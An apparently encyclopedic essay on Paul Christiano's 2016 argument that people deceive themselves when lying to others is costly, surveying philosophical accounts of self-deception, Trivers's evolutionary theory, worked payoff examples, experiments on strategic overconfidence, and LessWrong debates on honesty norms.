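# Paul Christiano's "If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves"

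## Self-deception as a way to deceive others: the idea before 2016

In the short essay *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attributes many apparent cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) to "a strong desire to look good and a limited ability to lie". On this view, accuracy is not the main purpose of people's conscious beliefs, and someone who cannot lie successfully may come to believe the falsehood instead.

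Before the essay appeared, philosophers had argued for decades about how people can deceive themselves at all, and evolutionary biologists had proposed a function for self-deception in the 1970s. By 2009, writers on reasoning well were disagreeing about how being honest with others affects honesty with oneself.

### One mind as deceiver and deceived

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Self-deception is holding a belief because of a motive, against evidence one has or could easily get. It usually results from motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. The *Motivated Reasoning* page on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and AI, defines the term more loosely, as any mental process that leads to a desired conclusion,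 whether or not the conclusion is true. Motivated reasoning doesn't always end in self-deception. A patient who keeps changing doctors until one tells him he is healthy may in fact be healthy.

Philosophers agree on very little about self-deception. *Self-Deception* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal description: because of some motive or emotion, a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Modeling this on ordinary deception leads to two paradoxes. When Ann deceives Bob, she knows the truth and intentionally gets him to believe something false. In self-deception, Ann and Bob are the same person. The "static" paradox is about the resulting state of mind, since that person would have to believe a thing and its opposite at once, in full awareness.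 The "dynamic" paradox is about the process, since a trick works only on someone who does not know about it, and self-deceivers would have to fall for a trick they planned themselves.

Some philosophers hold that self-deception is intentional, and explain how it is possible by dividing the mind or spreading the deception over time. In an example of the second approach, an official destroys the records of a crime, plants false diary entries, and forgets over the following months that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and sincerely concludes that she is innocent. She never holds contradictory beliefs at the same time. But few everyday cases take that long. For example, an academic can convince herself that her article is excellent while reading the letter that rejects it.

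The philosopher Alfred Mele's account of self-deception doesn't require an intention to deceive oneself. In the encyclopedia's example, a mother, Allison, believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, though most of the evidence she has points the other way. Her wish that this be true, or her fear that it isn't, biases how she handles the evidence. Mele's conditions for self-deception include that the belief is false, that the biased handling of the evidence caused it, and that the evidence she has favours the opposite conclusion. She need never have believed that her daughter had learning difficulties.

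Cutting a search short shows how little machinery this takes. Suppose Allison asks her daughter's teachers one at a time, up to five of them, and stops as soon as the reassuring answers outnumber the worrying ones. Suppose too that each answer is as likely to worry her as to reassure her. If she always asked all five, she would come away with a reassuring majority half the time. With her stopping rule she comes away reassured in 11 cases out of 16, or about 69 per cent. She has misread nobody and told herself nothing she thought false. All the bias sits in the moment at which she stopped asking. (In such a case the evidence she actually holds favours her belief, and it is the evidence she could easily have got that might not. Mele offers his conditions as jointly sufficient, not as necessary, so the case may still count.)

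Critics asked Mele why this does not happen all the time, since people want many things to be true but believe only some of them. He replied that it depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. Someone who loves a particular chocolate would be happier wrongly believing that no exploited farmer grew the cocoa than wrongly believing that one did, so he asks for less evidence before accepting the comfortable answer. If a comfortable mistake would have serious consequences, we should expect him to be more careful. Nothing in Mele's reply limits these consequences to private ones, so they can include what other people will think of a belief, or of a person who admits to it.

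### Trivers: the liar who does not know

Mele's account explains how self-deception can happen, but not why minds are so prone to it. Robert Trivers, an American evolutionary biologist, had suggested a reason in 1976, in a few lines of his foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's book on evolution. He reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Deception often pays. An animal that makes a rival overestimate its strength, or a person who makes a partner overestimate his loyalty, gets something without having earned it.
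2. Those who fall for the deception lose by it, so natural selection favours the ability to spot deceivers.
3. A conscious liar knows the truth, and the knowledge shows in his behaviour.
4. Someone who believes the falsehood has no such knowledge to give away. The better others become at spotting lies, the more selection favours a degree of self-deception in the people who tell them.

Trivers concluded from this that evolution does not always give animals more accurate pictures of the world. Accurate beliefs help an animal avoid danger, but if he is right, evolution can favor false beliefs about any subject on which misleading others is useful. One's own abilities and motives are the obvious candidates.

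The argument depends mostly on the third step, a claim about how people behave when they lie. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes Trivers on three general signs of lying, which matter most among strangers, who don't know how the speaker normally behaves. The first is nervousness, since a liar has reason to fear the consequences of being caught. The second is control, because the liar tries to suppress the nervousness and comes across as planned and rehearsed. The third is cognitive load, the mental effort of holding back the truth while building a plausible falsehood and telling it convincingly. All three come from knowing that one is lying, so someone who sincerely believes the same falsehood avoids them.

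Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) gave a fuller statement of the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, 35 years after the foreword. They argued that self-deception evolved to help people deceive one another by removing the cues that conscious deception gives off. William von Hippel is a psychologist, and the article combines Trivers's evolutionary reasoning with experimental research on memory, attitudes and attention. According to the article, self-deception also saves the mental effort of lying and may lessen the punishment if the truth comes out, presumably because people punish lies more harshly than mistakes. It can also help when there is no particular lie to tell, because people who think better of themselves than the facts warrant show more confidence, which brings social rewards.

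Rough symbols make the trade easier to see. Let a falsehood bring a gain *g* if it works and a penalty *c* if others see through it, let *d* be the chance that they see through a conscious liar, and let *k* be the effort of lying. For someone who sincerely believes the falsehood, the chance falls to *d′* and the penalty to *c′*, but he now bears a cost *e* from acting on a false belief. Believing the falsehood beats lying when

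(*d* − *d′*)*g* + (*dc* − *d′c′*) + *k* > *e*.

The terms on the left are the three benefits of self-deception in von Hippel and Trivers's account, applied to a particular deception: fewer cues that reveal the lie, milder punishment if it is discovered, and less mental effort. The right-hand side explains why people don't deceive themselves about everything. A man who never has to fight loses little by overrating his courage. But if he overrates the thickness of the ice on a lake, he may drown, and the mistake doesn't help him impress anyone. So the theory predicts that people deceive themselves mostly where a false belief does them little harm and a lie is easy to catch.

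Von Hippel and Trivers also had to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. They appeal to divisions between conscious and unconscious memories, between conscious and unconscious attitudes, and between automatic and deliberately controlled processes. Part of the mind can then hold the truth while the person sincerely says something false. This account is closer to those of the philosophers who divide the mind than to Mele's. But the evolutionary argument really only requires a speaker who is unaware of saying anything false. Allison, who stopped asking the teachers too soon, fits that description even if no part of her mind holds the truth.

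One of the conditions Mele added in 2012 complicates Trivers's theory, because it requires the self-deceiver to consciously believe there is a significant chance that she is wrong. Such a person still has something to be nervous about. If self-deception typically leaves some doubt, it would reduce the signs of lying without removing them, and *d′* would be between zero and *d*. That may be enough for the theory. Experiments can test whether people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists as an open dispute whether self-deception is an adaptation or a by-product of evolution.

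### Does honesty with others help or hurt?

If lying to others and lying to oneself are connected, then a habit of telling the truth should affect what a person is able to believe. This matters in practice to someone who wants to reason well, but it is much less obvious whether the habit would make their beliefs more or less accurate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, took up the question in "Honesty: Beyond Internal Truth" (dated 6 June 2009 in the index on LessWrong's *Honesty* page). He had noticed that the people he knew who worked hardest at being rational were also unusually honest. This puzzled him a little, because probability theory doesn't require anyone to say what they think. He first guessed that such people respect the truth. He also noticed that the first words he spoke sometimes distorted events slightly towards how they should have gone, and that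 this felt just like rationalising in private. He suspected that the same mental machinery produces both and switches on whenever reality becomes inconvenient.

For example, while writing up a conversation for the post, he noticed that the sentence would read better if the other man had answered "Of course", but he could not remember whether the man had. He thought that in speech he might well have added the words without noticing.

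If Yudkowsky is right, people who lie more to others also lie more to themselves, and practice at resisting either kind of lie helps them resist the other. He also reported the opposite advice, which a man had urged on him and he did not accept, that someone who wants to be more rational should allow himself to lie to others so that he isn't tempted to deceive himself. On that view everyone lies, and the only choice is whether to do it consciously. Yudkowsky asked the man whether telling the truth had hurt him in the past. The man said it had, which made Yudkowsky less sure that his own policy would suit everybody. Yudkowsky wrote that he is good with words and can often use careful phrasing to soften a blow that someone else could soften only by lying.

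The post *know thyself vs know one another*, also on LessWrong, turns the advice that Yudkowsky rejected into an argument. It begins with a friend who promises to repeat anything you say to anyone who asks, so you would be careful what you told that friend. A person who has resolved always to report his thoughts to others has the same reason to be careful with himself. He will have to pass on whatever he learns about his own opinions, which gives him a motive not to learn what they are.

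In Christiano's example, you have a friend called Errol who makes art, and you have committed yourself to telling him and your other friends the truth. When you look at his pictures to work out what you think of them, you have a mixed experience that is hard to name. You are tempted to interpret it, quite sincerely, as "I like this", because that would spare you an unpleasant conversation. You then tell Errol that you like his work. You have kept your promise and haven't lied, but both of you are now wrong about what you think. If you had been willing to lie to Errol, you could have admitted to yourself that the pictures bored you and told him they were lovely. Errol would be no worse informed, and you would know your own opinion. Christiano concludes that being willing to lie is the better policy for someone who loves the truth.

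The conclusion follows if you nearly always give in to the temptation. Suppose instead that you give in with probability *q* when you dislike the art. Under the honest policy, you and Errol both know your real opinion with probability 1 − *q*, so on average 2(1 − *q*) people know it. Under the lying policy, you always know it and Errol doesn't, so the number is always one. Lying therefore leaves more people informed only if *q* is above one half, and this threshold rises with the number of friends listening, reaching four fifths with four friends. If you count only your own knowledge, lying is better at any *q* above zero. So the argument is a strong warning about what a promise of honesty may do to the person who makes it, but a much weaker case that such promises leave people in general worse informed.

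The post rests on two assumptions, which Christiano states but supports only by saying that both seem true. The first is that people do not have full conscious control over how deluded they are about the contents of their own minds. If you had full control, you could decide to look at Errol's pictures honestly, and the promise would do no harm. The second is that the unconscious parts of the mind that do have this control respond to incentives. If they didn't, you might still fool yourself about the pictures, but the promise wouldn't make you do so more often.

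Trivers's theory gives the second assumption only limited support. Natural selection works over many generations, and it could have left people with a fixed tendency to flatter themselves that no promise or rule would alter. A resolution made last week can change what someone believes about a painting only if the mind adjusts its self-deception within a lifetime, perhaps within a conversation, to how much honesty would harm that person at that moment. It could do so if, as Mele suggests, people demand more evidence for conclusions that would harm them more.

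## What Christiano argued in November 2016

Christiano published the essay on his blog, The Sideways View, and linked to it from LessWrong on 26 November 2016. He opens with a claim about "many apparent cognitive biases" and writes that this view, taken seriously, has "significant implications for how we ought to reason and behave".

The biases are described as "apparent" and may not be malfunctions. If a man overrates his own work and other people think better of him for it, his error is useful to him. A lecture on overconfidence will probably not cure him, since he will still be rewarded for it. The thesis is also limited to "many" biases, so it doesn't need to cover someone who misjudges the odds in a private game of cards, with nobody to impress.

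The steps below reconstruct the longer argument needed to get from this thesis to a prediction about what happens when lying becomes harder. They are not Christiano's own list. The application to honesty norms (shared rules that penalise people for saying what they do not believe) and to transparency (how easily others can tell what someone believes or intends) is also part of the reconstruction. The case of Errol's pictures and the advice to stay willing to lie come from a post by Katja Grace.

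1. People want others to think well of them, often better than the facts justify.
2. They lie badly enough that telling a lie is a real risk.
3. When they are not lying, they say what they consciously believe. A false belief therefore lets them make a flattering claim without running that risk.
4. Their beliefs can bend towards whatever it would be useful to say.

So if lying becomes more costly while flattering claims still pay, some people who would have lied will come to believe the claim instead.

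The first two premises come from Christiano's opening sentence. Neither is very controversial, though one could question how limited the ability to lie is, since people often get away with small lies. *Trivers on Self-Deception*, a post on LessWrong, speculates that our ancestors may have been good at catching lies simply because they spent their lives among the same group of under two hundred people. A mind that evolved in such a group might overestimate the risk of lying among strangers in a city.

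The argument depends mostly on the claim that beliefs can shift to suit what people want to say. If they couldn't, making lying harder or riskier would just make people more candid. As in Grace's argument, beliefs must also shift quickly enough to follow a new rule or a better lie detector. Christiano's statement that beliefs are not mostly optimised for accuracy gives the prediction little support, because it would be true even if people had only a fixed, inherited vanity. Scientific American describes an experiment that provides some evidence of quick shifts, in which researchers paid people to make a stranger look good and those people came to think better of him themselves.

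### A project with a 40 per cent chance

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. A manager tells her board that a project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, though the evidence supports 40 per cent. The claim gains her 10 units of standing. If she is lying, the board finds out with probability *p*, and she then loses 30. If she has convinced herself that the 80 per cent figure is right, there is no lie to discover, but she makes worse plans and loses 6. If she says 40 per cent, she gains and loses nothing.

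| What she does | Payoff if *p* = 0.1 | Payoff if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says 80%, believes 40% | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Says 80%, believes 80% | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Says 40%, believes 40% | 0 | 0 |

When the board rarely catches lies, her best option is to lie. Once *p* passes 0.2, she does better by believing the claim herself. If she couldn't fool herself, the board's vigilance would make her candid once *p* passed one third. Because she can, candour is never her best option, whatever the value of *p*.

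The board hears "80 per cent" in both columns, so its extra vigilance has gained it nothing. The board may even be worse off, because the manager who was lying at least knew the real figure and could quietly arrange a second supplier, whereas now nobody knows it.

In general, with *g*, *c* and *e* standing for the gain, the penalty and the cost of error as before, lying pays *g* − *pc*, self-deception pays *g* − *e*, and candour pays 0. Self-deception is therefore the best of the three when

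*e* < *g* and *e* < *pc*.

Self-deception is the manager's best option only if the loss from the error is smaller than both the gain from the claim and the expected penalty for lying. The inequality in the previous section compared self-deception only with lying, so it didn't include the condition *e* < *g*. An honesty norm has a chance of working when that condition fails. With *p* at 0.5, the manager does best to be candid if the gain falls below 6, perhaps because the board stops favouring managers who promise more, or if the loss from the error rises above 10, for example because late projects start to come out of her own budget. With *p* at 0.1, neither change would be enough by itself, since she would go back to lying. The argument therefore shows only that honesty norms can fail when they raise the penalty for lying without changing the reward for the flattering claim.

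The board could also penalise her for promising 80 per cent and finishing late, whatever she believed when she said it. In this example, an expected penalty of more than 4 would remove the advantage of self-deception. This remedy may not always work. Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy or How I Ever Get Anything Done* (2021) quotes a passage on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. According to the passage, wishful thinking sometimes causes the fallacy, but it frequently occurs even when people are penalised for underestimating. It also occurs in engineers' estimates of how long power station repairs will take. A manager who says 80 per cent may have miscalculated rather than deceived herself, and then neither better lie detection nor a smaller reward will do much to correct her.

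The manager may also be optimistic for her own comfort. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2008) presents a formal model in which people are happier if they believe that little work lies ahead, but acting on that belief makes them spread the work badly over time. Some optimism is optimal in the model when both effects are weighed. The 6 units the manager loses to bad plans are the same kind of loss as the one from badly spread work. But the benefit in this model doesn't depend on an audience, so if part of her 10 units is private comfort, she would keep that part even if the board stopped being impressed.

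The example also treats belief as all or nothing, which makes candour look easier than it probably is. Suppose lying is too risky at any size, but she can talk herself into any figure between 40 and 80 per cent. Her gain is proportional to the exaggeration, while the harm grows with the square of the exaggeration, because an error of five points seldom spoils a plan and an error of forty points often does. If the full exaggeration still brings a gain of 10 and a harm of 6, her best belief is about 73 per cent. If the gain drops to 4, which was enough to make her candid before, her best belief is still about 53 per cent. Under these assumptions, a smaller reward reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

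### The rule in "Integrity for consequentialists"

Twelve days before the essay on lying, Christiano published *Integrity for consequentialists*, a post for people who judge actions only by their consequences. Such people are hard to trust because, as Benjamin Hoffman observed in *Taking integrity literally*, simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to favour tricking others for the greater good. Christiano's solution is to weigh the consequences of each option as usual, while pretending that choosing it would let everyone know that he is "the kind of person who picks that option".

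If you have told Christiano a secret and he is tempted to pass it on, he considers what would have happened if you had known in advance that he would. You would probably not have told him, and he thinks that loss is usually larger than anything he could gain by talking. He reasons this way even though you have already told him, deciding as if he did not yet know whether you would.

The rule allows some lies. Christiano writes that he "will probably lie" if someone asks him a question and refusing to answer would itself give the answer away. A reader suggested refusing some harmless questions as well, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Christiano also finds absolute rules about promises too demanding, and remarks that the people he knows who take promises most seriously "basically never make them". This is close to the worry about honesty norms, which is that when a rule makes one kind of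 failure very serious, people may move to behaviour that the rule doesn't cover.

Other people do not really learn Christiano's character from a single choice, so he has to explain why he should act as if they did. He answers that their expectations of him come from past dealings with him and with people like him, from his reputation, from reasoning about what he might do, and from attempts to read his intentions in his speech and body language. Each of these gives him some reason to behave well. The attempts to read him matter most here, because they limit a person's ability to lie. In his 14 November post, Christiano treated them as a reason to be trustworthy, since someone who would betray you may well look like it. In his 26 November post, he used the same limited ability to lie to explain why people hold false beliefs. The two posts are consistent, because a person whom others can read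 can look trustworthy either by being trustworthy or by sincerely but wrongly believing that he is.

Christiano also argues that bad behaviour is less tempting than it seems when the chance of discovery is small. Suppose Alice has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano expects her to react roughly ten times as strongly if she catches Bob at the lower odds, because she needs a bigger penalty to deter him, she has seen fewer such cases and so learns more from each, and people are especially suspicious of anyone who cheats when he will probably get away with it. Bob's expected penalty is therefore about the same in both cases.

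This changes the manager's choice. If the penalty is 30 when the board catches half of all lies, it would be 150 when the board catches one in ten, so the expected penalty would be 15 either way. Lying would then have an expected value of −5 even at *p* = 0.1, and self-deception would be the better choice there too. So if Christiano is right about penalties, people have reason to believe their own claims even where a lie would probably succeed. A reader objected that we can rarely infer what odds a rule-breaker thought he faced, which seems a fair reason to doubt that penalties adjust this precisely. To the extent that they don't, lying remains the better choice where others seldom catch it.

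At first, it seems that someone who followed Christiano's rule would feel the pressure that the later essay describes. The manager imagines the board knowing that she would say 80 per cent even if she believed 40. Her claim would then be worthless, so she rules out lying. Giving her sincere estimate passes the test. But the real board still rewards a high figure with 10 units, and she can collect them if her sincere estimate happens to be 80. The rule leaves her with self-deception, which gains her 4 units, and candour, which gains her nothing.

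To follow the rule, she must also judge what kind of person she is, and on Trivers's theory, their own motives are among the things people are most likely to deceive themselves about. Someone who breaks a promise can class himself with people who do so when their family needs them or with people who do so when they are bored, and he has good reason to prefer the first description.

The best reply is to apply the rule earlier, to the way she arrives at her estimate. Suppose she imagines everyone knowing that she stops checking the schedule as soon as it looks good, and that the projects she rates at 80 per cent finish on time only 40 per cent of the time. The board would then treat her 80 per cent as 40 per cent. She would gain nothing, still lose 6 from the bad plans, and do better by being candid. Taken literally, then, the rule forbids flattering oneself as firmly as it forbids lying, and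 following it would mean looking up how long the last project took.

This reply works as an account of what the rule recommends, but it is less convincing about what a person who adopts the rule will do. She can apply the rule only when she notices that she has a choice, and much motivated reasoning happens without her noticing one. Her gain also disappears only in her imagination, so if real rewards bias her beliefs, the 10 units on offer from the real board will keep biasing them. The reply helps most where the search for evidence involves definite decisions, such as whether to ask one more colleague.

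The pressure should at least be weaker than under a flat ban on lying. If Errol would be glad to have a friend who praises his pictures whatever she thinks of them, the rule allows her to compliment them, and she is free to notice that they bore her. Christiano similarly said in the comments that it can be fine to say something mean about a person in private that he would not say to their face, provided that person would not mind knowing that he does such things.

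Six years later, in another comment, he wrote that he still broadly endorsed *Integrity for consequentialists* but was less sure of everything in this area. He had become more sympathetic to moral norms that do not rest on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify such norms on purely consequentialist grounds had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

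## Do people deceive themselves in order to persuade? Objections and experiments

Whether a rule against lying makes people deceive themselves depends on how they react when lying becomes riskier. Most experiments on Trivers's theory instead tested whether people inflate their beliefs when they have someone to persuade, and whether doing so makes them more persuasive. The evidence is good for the first effect and thinner for the second. Someone could show both effects and still switch to telling the truth when the risk of getting caught rises.

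### Objections to the theory

The theory assumes that liars are more likely to be caught if they know the truth. But Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) acknowledge in *Deception and Self-Deception* that people in laboratories do only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. If lies are that hard to detect, liars gain little by believing them. They reply that laboratory studies may understate people's ability to spot lies, because outside the laboratory we try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers.

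A listener can also ignore the speaker's manner and check the story by asking for details or comparing it with what the speaker said last week. Sincerity doesn't help the speaker pass these checks, and it may even hurt, since a liar who knows the truth can avoid the awkward facts. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports a related doubt from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The best reply is probably that self-deception gives people arguments as well as a convincing manner, since someone who has looked only for favourable evidence has plenty of it to offer when questioned.

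The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), a commentary on the article by von Hippel and Trivers. He accepted that self-deception could evolve where there is an audience to fool, but thought that psychologists applied the idea too freely. In his view, self-deception requires both an accurate and an inaccurate representation of the same fact, and the part of the mind that has the accurate one must control what the other part learns. By this definition, an inaccurate thermostat is not deceiving itself. Pinker asked whether people who overrate their own looks have an accurate picture of their faces stored anywhere in the brain.

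Mercier also objects to the word "self-deception", and Scientific American reports that Trivers and von Hippel disagree with him. The dispute matters to Christiano's argument mainly because the bias could do less harm if the mind also stores an accurate version of the facts. Another commentary on the 2011 article suggested that self-deception lasts only as long as the deception of others, after which the person remembers the truth. That can happen only if the person's mind stored an accurate version.

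### Beliefs with an audience in prospect

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied how people gather evidence before they try to persuade. They asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus for effectiveness. Some had to make him likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Everyone watched short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. Some viewers saw him return a wallet and recycle at the start, then punch a friend and catcall by the end. Others saw his behavior improve.

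People paid to make Mark likable stopped watching him sooner if they saw his good side first. They then thought better of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Allison did much the same with her daughter's teachers. It is less clear that the speechwriters deceived themselves. Someone paid to praise Mark who has just watched him return a wallet has the material she needs and little reason to keep watching. She can fairly conclude from what she saw that he is nice, but her mistake is to forget that she saw little else because she already had enough for her speech.

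Schwardmann and van der Weele paid people to state their beliefs honestly in private, which makes mere posturing less likely. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well, and the other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top two of a group of four. The average estimate was 62.0 per cent among those expecting interviews and 57.8 per cent among the others. The difference was barely significant, and it isn't significant without one very pessimistic person in the second group. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 new people, the gap was larger, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent.

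Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) found a smaller effect in *Strategically delusional*. Their 600 online participants took a quiz. Half of them then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, before estimating their own scores for a reward. The other half did these two tasks in the opposite order, and nobody knew about the second task while doing the first. Those who wrote first estimated that they had answered 23.2 questions correctly, against 22.5 for the others, though the two groups had done about equally well. Both groups underestimated their scores but overestimated their rank, so writing first made people more accurate about their scores and less accurate about their rank.

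Some participants could choose ten questions and see whether they had answered them correctly. The people paid for accuracy looked for their mistakes, and their success rate was about 12 points lower on the questions they chose than on the whole quiz. The people preparing to persuade chose a representative sample. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the persuaders' success rate was 12 points higher on the questions they chose than on the whole quiz. So having an audience to persuade may lead people to deceive themselves partly by making them skip unpleasant checks. However, letting people choose questions did not clearly widen the gap in beliefs between the two groups. The persuaders also gave their estimates after writing the essay, so writing it, rather than expecting to write it, may have changed their minds.

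The largest study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organisers assign the sides at random, and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters answered factual questions for money. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, they were asked whether more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The two sides differed by about 7 percentage points on such facts, each leaning towards the answer that helped its case. They also differed by 6 points on which side would win the same debate in other rooms. Donations to charities connected with the motion did not clearly differ between the sides until after the debate.

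Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably narrow these gaps. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts, but were just as biased about which side would win. At the two online tournaments, about 80 per cent of the factual bias measured after the debates remained on the second day, even though the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people return to accurate beliefs once they stop trying to persuade.

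These effects are modest. The shift was about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the Munich experiments, 0.1 in the online quiz and 0.25 for the debaters' beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues list earlier laboratory studies, most of which report much larger effects, but they also note that a repeat of one well-known bargaining experiment found effects about half the original size.

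### What people believe when nobody is listening

Half the people in any group of four are in its top two, so accurate estimates in Munich would have averaged 50 per cent. People who expected no interviews overestimated by about 8 percentage points in the first experiment and 4 in the second. Expecting interviews added another 4 and 6 points. Roughly half of the overconfidence therefore came from something other than the expected interviews.

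Psychologists have usually said that people overrate themselves because it feels good or keeps them motivated. If they do it for comfort, they should do it whether or not they have an audience. If they do it for motivation, they should do it before a task but have no reason to afterwards. If they do it to persuade, they should do it less when there is nobody to persuade. The Munich participants made their estimates after finishing the test, so motivation explains those estimates poorly. Comfort could explain why those who expected no interviews were overconfident, and persuasion explains why those who expected interviews were more overconfident.

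A defender of Trivers could say that people have an audience so often that they overrate themselves out of habit, even when alone. That may be true, but a fixed habit would not support Christiano's prediction.

Pinker argues that motivation is a poor reason for false beliefs to evolve. Suppose a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying. A mind that acts only when the chance exceeds 50 per cent would have to delude itself, perhaps into believing the chance is 70 per cent, whereas a mind that acts above 30 per cent could see the odds correctly and still try. The false belief also causes trouble elsewhere. If you keep dressing too warmly, you could alter your thermometer to show a higher temperature, but then you would leave your potted plants outside on a freezing night. It would be better to change your rule for when to wear a sweater. This solution doesn't work when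 you need to persuade an audience, because changing your own rule for action doesn't hide what you know from other people.

A study by von Hippel and collaborators offers some evidence on the benefits too. It followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years, Scientific American reports. Boys who overrated their athletic ability or intelligence did not have better mental health or better results later. Those who overrated their athletic ability did become more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not, perhaps because the boys cared more about sport. The study did not assign confidence at random, so something else about the confident boys may have made them popular.

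### Does believing it help?

Schwardmann and van der Weele altered people's confidence at random by showing each contestant a coloured ball before the interviews. The ball indicated whether the contestant was in the top two, but it was right only three times in four. In the interview, contestants could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. The interviewers earned money for judging them accurately.

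Each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by about 0.32 points, or 0.29 when the researchers held the stated number constant. If two contestants both say 80 per cent but one privately thinks 60, the second figure implies that the interviewer's estimate would be about 6 points higher for the sincere one, with an uncertainty range from under 1 point to 11. This comes close to the comparison between a believer and a liar that Trivers's theory needs. But the extra confidence came from a lucky ball, not self-deception, and interviewers could not ask follow-up questions.

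In the quiz study, reviewers only read the essays, so writers could not have given themselves away by looking nervous. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each extra question writers believed they had answered correctly raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6 of a question. This figure assumes that writing the essay before estimating their score changed what people wrote only by making them more confident. That is a strong assumption, since people who have just given a sober estimate may feel bound by it when they write. At the debating tournaments, speakers whose beliefs happened to suit their side scored slightly higher, but the evidence was weak.

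### When lying becomes riskier

The debaters' behaviour is hard to explain if fear of getting caught drives self-deception. Everyone knows that the sides are assigned at random, so a debater who argues against her own opinion is not lying, and nobody will punish her for it. By the reasoning of the manager's example, she should make the case without believing it, yet her beliefs still shift. Conviction might still improve her delivery, but a simpler explanation is that she spent 15 minutes looking for arguments on one side. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues attribute 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence to this imbalance. They cannot tell whether the shift is a strategy or a by-product of preparing. If it is a by-product, a higher penalty for lying would not necessarily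 increase it.

None of these experiments varied how risky it was to lie and then measured what people privately believed. In a third of the Munich sessions, interviewers took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies from signs such as fidgeting and fast breathing. But the contestants did not know about the lesson, so it could not have changed their beliefs. A fault in the randomisation also makes the interviewers' judgements hard to interpret.

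The 2011 commentary about memory came closer. It argued that high-status people are better at catching lies, so anyone who wants to deceive them has more need to deceive themselves first. In the experiments it reported, low-status participants unconsciously kept information from themselves when they had a reason to deceive someone of high status, but not when the other person was their equal. This is the pattern Christiano's prediction requires, but it is weak support because a superior is also more intimidating than an equal and usually has more to give.

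Schwardmann and colleagues tried a different remedy by making false beliefs more expensive. At the online tournaments, they varied the prize for an accurate answer between €5 and €50. The bias about facts did not shrink. The bias about which side would win fell from 9 points to 5, but that could be chance. Even with the larger prize, the bias cost a debater only about €2 on average, so this hardly settles what a manager would do if she had to pay for late projects out of her own budget.

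A more direct experiment could adapt the Munich design. After contestants took the test, the researchers would tell them, truthfully, that they were going to face interviewers who catch either few lies or many, and that anyone caught would be fined. Contestants would then bet privately on their own results. The interviewers must never see these bets, or contestants would inflate them to support their claims. Another group would expect no interview. If Christiano is right, the private bets should be more optimistic when interviewers catch many lies. If the risk makes people candid instead, the bets should stay the same and the claims made to interviewers should fall to match them. If half the effect of having an audience depends on the risk of getting caught, the experiment would need about 650 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that part of the effect.

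## Honesty norms for communities and AI systems since 2016

Communities that value honesty have had to choose their rules without such an experiment. On LessWrong, some writers would permit more lies so that people can stay honest with themselves. Others keep to strict honesty and also train themselves against self-deception, or judge rationalising almost as severely as lying. Benjamin Hoffman and some readers of the essay responded to Christiano directly. The other writers took up the question for different reasons, and the link between their views and his prediction is an inference.

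### Running late for a meeting

In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman quotes Christiano's example of a late arrival. Christiano has agreed to meet you at noon, but he loses track of time and leaves ten minutes late. If he tells you he'll arrive at 12:05 and arrives at 12:10, you blame five minutes on his mistake and five on bad luck. If he tells you 12:10, you blame all ten on his mistake. The earlier estimate makes him look better, and since he is unwilling to lie to a friend, he has a motive to believe it. He reports that people, himself included, stay too optimistic about arrival times even when they know about the bias.

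One reader objected that they would think better of someone who said 12:10 and then arrived at 12:10. Another participant replied with a subtler case, in which you are equally likely to arrive at 12:05 or 12:15 and can say either 12:10 or 12:07. A friend will struggle to detect the bias if you say 12:07. On average you arrive three minutes later than you said, but each arrival is five minutes from the average, so the friend would need records of about a dozen late arrivals to tell the bias from luck. Friends who compare notes would detect it sooner.

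Hoffman used to underestimate his lateness in this way. The bias annoyed him, so he resolved to stop defending the original time and to include likely delays in his estimate. Now he quite often says he is running five or ten minutes late and arrives on time. He thinks this should be impossible if Christiano's model is right, but that claim seems too strong. The model requires rewards to influence beliefs, but something else can counteract that influence, and Hoffman admits that his estimates are probably still a little optimistic.

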